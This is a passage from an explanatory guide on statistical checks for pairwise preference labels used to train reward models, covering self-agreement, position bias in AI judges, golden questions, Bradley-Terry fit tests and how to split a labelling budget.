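This exaggeration helps if the minority labels are all errors, because it moves the win rate back towards 100%. But if 60% of people really prefer one style and 40% the other, it misrepresents their preferences, and optimisation adds to the effect. With β = 5 and a base policy that uses both styles equally, the trained system would choose the majority's style 88% of the time with soft labels, 95% with majority labels and 99.8% with unanimous pairs only. With β = 1 and soft labels, it would choose that style 60% of the time, matching the population.

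A developer can offset larger gaps with a smaller β, but that doesn't restore the dropped pairs. Dropping every disputed pair removes most of the labels on questions that divide people, so the reward model has to score responses to those questions by extrapolating from questions on which people agree.

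## How can one find out which noise model suits a set of labels?

Error and disagreement need different remedies, but a file with one anonymous label per pair doesn't show which caused the conflicts. Researchers therefore have to plan most of the useful checks before labelling starts. Some checks need repeated labels or test questions, and others are possible only once enough pairs are labelled.

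### Asking again

The first check is to show a labeller the same pair twice, ideally some days apart. About 200 repeated pairs are enough to estimate a self-agreement rate near 70% to within six percentage points. The order in which the two answers appear should stay the same, or position bias will look like inconsistency. This check reveals random slips and weak preferences, but it misses any error a person makes every time, such as always picking the longer answer.

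Giving the same pair to several people, and to each of them twice, shows how often people agree with each other and with themselves. If the two rates are about the same, a single set of scores can account for most of the disagreement. If people agree with themselves much more often, the model needs to allow for differences between groups or individuals. Neither rate reveals a mistake that everyone shares.

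### Swapping the order

Showing each pair in both orders tests for position bias, but a labeller with no clear preference may also change their answer. The direction of the changes helps to separate the two causes, because indecision would favour the first and second positions about equally. In Brocai and Becker's tests of AI judges, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini each changed their choice on about a fifth of the school-text pairs. When mini changed its choice, it picked whichever text came first 97% of the time, which is a strong bias. Nano did so 61% of the time, much closer to an even split.

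On student essays, mini's position bias reversed, and 97% of its changes favoured the second text. A correction estimated on one kind of text may therefore be wrong for another. Mini still ranked the essays more accurately than nano did, so a strong position bias does not necessarily make a ranking inaccurate if every pair appears in both orders.

AI judges can also be sensitive to details that a swap doesn't test. When Jha changed only a judge's required answer format, the judge matched its earlier verdicts on 47.2% of 500 items.

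### Questions with known answers

Test questions with known answers, often called golden questions, measure skill and attention directly. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 15, a labeller who answers by tossing a coin has about a 2% chance of passing, and one who is right 90% of the time has about a 99% chance.

The difficulty of the questions matters as much as their number, because errors on easy questions point to a model with a flip rate, while errors only on hard ones point to a model with a separate precision for each labeller. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) includes a model of the second kind, in which a labeller's commitment sets the steepness of the Bradley-Terry curve.

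Reward models usually assume that labellers follow an ideal noise model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats how closely they follow it as something to measure. Golden questions can't measure this for matters of taste, which have no known answer.

### Triples

Once people have compared all three pairs among three items, one can check the results against each other. Under Bradley-Terry, two of the win probabilities determine the third, as *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) points out. A triple can therefore contradict the model without forming a cycle.

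Among the three essays used earlier to illustrate fitting, E beat F 9–6 and F beat G 9–6, which are odds of 1.5 each. Under Bradley-Terry, E should beat G at odds of 2.25, or 69% of the time, but it won 13 of 15 comparisons, or 87%. The discrepancy in log-odds is 1.06, and its standard error is also 1.06, so chance could easily explain it. With ten times as many labels in the same proportions, the discrepancy would be more than three standard errors, which would be good evidence against Bradley-Terry.

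Counting cycles is a much weaker check. If three items are equally good, their majorities form a cycle one time in four by chance, so a cycle among nearly equal items means little. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) compares the Kendall-Smith test, which counts cyclic triples, with a test that adds up the squared gaps between the observed results and those predicted from scores. The simulations used numerical answers (how much better one item is) for 30 items, with ten comparisons per pair and two built-in cyclic triples. The Kendall-Smith test detected the lack of fit in 7.8% of simulations, and the squared-gap test detected it in 81.8%.

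No such test is possible if the compared pairs contain no closed loop, as in the four-item chain used earlier to show the effect of flips, because scores can then match every result exactly. Singh and Davidov also show that with one numerical answer per pair, the test needs extra information, such as the size of the random error. They suggest a version for Bradley-Terry but don't consider it fully satisfactory, because it doesn't account for the labels being simple wins and losses.

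Singh and Davidov's test found significant misfit in all nine NBA seasons they examined. But the teams in cycles changed considerably from season to season. A team in a cycle one season had a 51% chance of being in one the next, compared with 39% for other teams. Their method for identifying these teams counts every observed cycle, including those due to chance.

If cycles are real, a researcher can fit a model that allows them. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) splits each pair's log-odds into a score difference and a cyclic part. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) instead assumes that a small number of patterns can approximate the table of win probabilities.

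### Predicting labels left out of the fit

The last check is to fit competing models to part of the data and see which predicts the rest better. This works for comparing link functions and for testing whether an extra parameter, such as a flip rate, improves predictions enough to justify including it.

The check tests different things depending on what the researcher leaves out. Leaving out random labels tests predictions for pairs already in the fitting data. Leaving out whole pairs tests whether the scores predict new comparisons, which matters most in an unbalanced design. Leaving out whole labellers tests whether the results apply to new labellers.

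The share of correct predictions is a poor measure here. If one model gives an item a 75% chance of winning and another gives it 80%, both predict the same winner and so have the same accuracy. The average log-probability of the held-out labels can distinguish them, given enough labels. If the true rate is 80%, the better model's average is expected to be only 0.007 higher, and it takes about 1,100 labels for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

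A noise model can also predict held-out labels better without being closer to what people would say on reflection, because those labels can share the biases of the labels used to fit the model.

### A formal test of Bradley-Terry

Makur and Singh give a test for whether a set of labels could have come from a Bradley-Terry model. The null hypothesis is that every item i has a positive strength πᵢ and that P(i beats j) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ) for every compared pair. The alternative is that the win probabilities differ from every such model by at least some amount ε.

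The test first estimates the strengths with the random walk described earlier, which moves from each item towards those that beat it. If Bradley-Terry holds, then (πᵢ + πⱼ)P(i beats j) − πᵢ is zero for every pair. The statistic T estimates the sum of the squares of these differences. If i won Z of its k comparisons with j, the pair contributes

(πᵢ + πⱼ)² Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)) − 2πᵢ(πᵢ + πⱼ) Z/k + πᵢ²

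This formula expands the squared difference and replaces the win probability and its square with estimates. Chance variation makes the simple estimate of the square, (Z/k)², too high on average. The fraction Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)) avoids this because it is the share of all pairs of labels in which both labels favour i. Its denominator is zero when k = 1, so the test needs at least two labels per pair of items.

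The smallest departure the test can reliably detect is of the order

ε ≈ 1/√(nk)

for n items and k labels per pair. Here ε is roughly the typical gap between the true win probabilities and those of the nearest Bradley-Terry model. When people compare every pair, no test can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. By this formula, 100 items with two labels per pair reveal about as small a departure as 20 items with ten, since nk is 200 in both cases. More items help because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of strengths to estimate. The formula leaves out a constant, so it can't say that a particular dataset will reveal a departure of, say, 7 percentage points.

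The theory also doesn't supply a usable cut-off for T, so Makur and Singh propose two ways to find one. The first is to simulate many Bradley-Terry datasets of the same size and take the value of T that only 5% of them exceed. The second is to reshuffle the real labels by finding rings, in which j beat i, k beat j and i beat k, and reversing all three results. Under Bradley-Terry a ring and its reverse are equally probable, so the reshuffled data show what values T would take if the model were true. The two methods gave similar cut-offs.

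They applied the test to sports results. For one-day cricket between eight national teams, T exceeded the cut-off for most of the periods they tried, which they attribute partly to home advantage. In data from the NFL (American football), Bradley-Terry fitted well over a few seasons but not over many, probably because teams improve or decline. In labelling projects, position bias resembles home advantage, and a change of guidelines halfway through resembles a change in the teams. The test detects misfit from any of these causes but doesn't identify the cause.

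The test assumes independent labels, so it may raise a false alarm when a few people with strong tastes each label many pairs. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) extends the approach to other link functions by comparing the win probabilities with F(score difference), where F is the chosen link function.

In a balanced design, Bradley-Terry ranks items by their wins whether or not it fits, so a failed test matters more when the design is unbalanced or someone needs accurate win probabilities. Passing the test gives only limited reassurance. Makur and Singh note that with a fixed number of labels per pair, the smallest detectable departure from the model is about as large as one that can make the random-walk order differ from the Borda order.

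### When a good fit means nothing

Some measures of fit are close to perfect for almost any data. The documentation for Personality Project's *Thurstone Case V scaling*, a function in the statistical language R, gives an example in which 100 random rankings of five items produce a practically perfect fit.

The measure is one minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared observed shares. With 100 random rankings, the observed shares typically differ from 50% by about 5 percentage points. A model that predicts 50% for every pair, and so ranks nothing, therefore scores about 1 − 0.05²/0.5² = 0.99.

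A model can fit the labels even when the items do not differ. Random rankings follow Thurstone's model with all five scores equal, so even an ideal test of fit should accept them. The better test that the documentation suggests would therefore not be enough. A researcher should also check that the scores differ by more than their margins of error, and that the model predicts held-out labels better than a constant prediction of 50% does.

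*Louis Leon Thurstone in Monte Carlo* simulated comparison experiments under the Case V model to find how much scores vary by chance for a given number of items and observations. The simulations also show how much misfit to expect when the model is true, which gives a standard for judging the misfit in real data.

### One label on 3,000 pairs, or three on 1,000?

Labelling the same pairs more than once makes several of these checks possible, but leaves fewer labels for new pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per labelled pair, so 3,000 labels would cost $300 to $2,100.

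Suppose each label has an independent 20% chance of being a slip. With three labels per pair, the majority is wrong if two or three of them are slips, which happens with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

So the choice is between 3,000 single labels that are 80% accurate and 1,000 majority labels that are 89.6% accurate. The single labels carry a total of about 834 bits of information on which items are better, while the majority labels carry 518, or 594 if the researcher also records which pairs were unanimous.

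Labelling new pairs has an even greater advantage over relabelling old ones when labellers share errors. If everyone gets the same 20% of pairs wrong, a majority of three is still wrong 20% of the time, and the extra 2,000 labels don't improve accuracy. If everyone gets the same 10% of pairs wrong and individual slips add another 10% of errors, the majority is wrong about 13% of the time.

Labelling new pairs also estimates an average more precisely than relabelling the same ones. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of comparisons overall, but its win rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 30 points. One label on each of 3,000 prompts gives a standard error of 0.9 points, while three labels on each of 1,000 prompts give 1.2. This favours single labels for leaderboards, and for training a reward model that can combine evidence from many pairs.

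Collecting three labels per pair is worthwhile when each answer matters, as in a test set for checking AI judges. It also lets a project measure disagreement, identify near-ties and find careless labellers. A project can get much of this benefit by labelling most pairs once and a few three times. With 2,400 pairs labelled once and 200 labelled three times, it still uses 3,000 labels, and the 200 pairs are enough to estimate an agreement rate of 68% to within about five percentage points.

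Recent experiments support spreading labels over more items in some settings, though few test this exact choice on pairwise preferences. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) studied datasets in which several people label the emotion in a piece of speech or text. In all 15 comparisons, spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14. Extra labels on an item helped predict the rest of its panel's labels, but with diminishing returns. In one dataset, the first extra label reduced the prediction error by 0.583 and the second by 0.221.

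*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) instead favours more people per item. It estimated how many people per item make a statistical comparison most reliable. Taking account of how the same people behave across items raised that number from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another. The two studies have different aims. Spreading labels out covers more items, while a conclusion about what people in general think also needs enough people. Neither study used pairwise labels.

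For a fixed list of items, the choice of pairs matters too. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) used an AI judge to test a plan for ranking 50 paintings. Scores from 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs had a rank correlation of 0.986 with scores from all of them. This somewhat overstates the smaller design's accuracy, because the full ranking used the same 612 judgements along with the rest. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that when labels were scarce, the best method was an adaptive one similar to a Swiss chess tournament, which matches players with similar records. When labels were almost unlimited, a method based on Borda and Copeland scores gave better rankings than random pairs.

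More pairs don't help if the labels are bad enough. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the training data gave almost no improvement. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 carefully selected pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The selection combined human checks with automatic filtering, so this is evidence for quality control in general, not for labelling every pair three times.

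### Resampling people as well as labels

The usual way to estimate uncertainty is to draw a dataset of the same size at random from the real one, allowing repeats, then refit the ranking, and to do this perhaps 1,000 times. Drawing individual labels treats them as independent, which makes the margins of error too narrow when each person gives many labels.

In the earlier example, 30 people with fixed opinions each label one pair ten times. If 60% of the labels favour the first item, resampling the 300 labels individually gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. Resampling the 30 people, and keeping all ten labels from each person drawn, gives 8.9 points, which is the right figure for a claim about the wider population.

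A researcher can resample labels and, separately, resample people, then report the two margins of error side by side. If the margins are similar, it matters little which people gave the labels. If the margin from resampling people is much wider, recruiting more people will help more than collecting more labels from the same people. Resampling whole people already includes the random variation in their labels, so also resampling the labels within each person would count some of that variation twice.

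For AI models, the choice of prompts adds another source of uncertainty. The researcher can draw labellers and prompts separately, with replacement, then weight each label by multiplying the number of times its labeller and its prompt appear. If a labeller appears twice and a prompt three times, that labeller's label on that prompt counts six times. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* found that modelling labellers' behaviour across items made apparent differences less significant and increased the budget needed to establish them. Assigning separate batches to separate groups of labellers also added variation.

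The most useful results to report are how often each item came first across the resamples and the range of places it held in 95% of them. Resampling needs a reasonable number of labellers, since five can form only 126 different resamples. It is also less reliable when earlier labels determined which pairs came next, as Aczel and colleagues caution about two datasets they took from other researchers. No form of resampling reveals a bias that all the labellers share.

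### Matching the method to the labels

The right method depends on the design, the information kept about labellers, the main reason labels conflict and the purpose of the ranking. Jha recommends keeping each person's labels instead of only a combined answer, because methods that distinguish between labellers need the individual labels. In the table, "scores" means scores that give accurate win probabilities.

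| Pairs | Labeller identities | Main cause of conflict | Aim | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Kept or lost | Error | Order | Count wins; if identities are kept and quality is uneven, add a reliability for each labeller |
| Unbalanced | Lost | Error | Order | Bradley-Terry with a flip rate, plus direct comparisons between close rivals |
| Unbalanced | Kept | Error | Order | Crowd-BT or BBQ, with some golden questions |
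| Either | Lost | Error | Scores | Bradley-Terry or Thurstone with a flip rate, chosen by held-out prediction |
| Either | Kept | Error | Scores | A reliability or precision for each labeller, chosen by held-out prediction |
| Balanced | Kept or lost | Disagreement | Order | Borda for broad acceptability, Copeland for majority preference |
| Unbalanced | Kept or lost | Disagreement | Order | More labels to balance the design; otherwise Bradley-Terry, with a warning that the order may depend on the choice of pairs |
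| Either | Kept | Disagreement | Scores | Separate scores for groups, or a hierarchical model of individuals |
| Either | Lost | Disagreement | Scores | A model of overall win probabilities only; average satisfaction requires new data, such as second answers from the same people |
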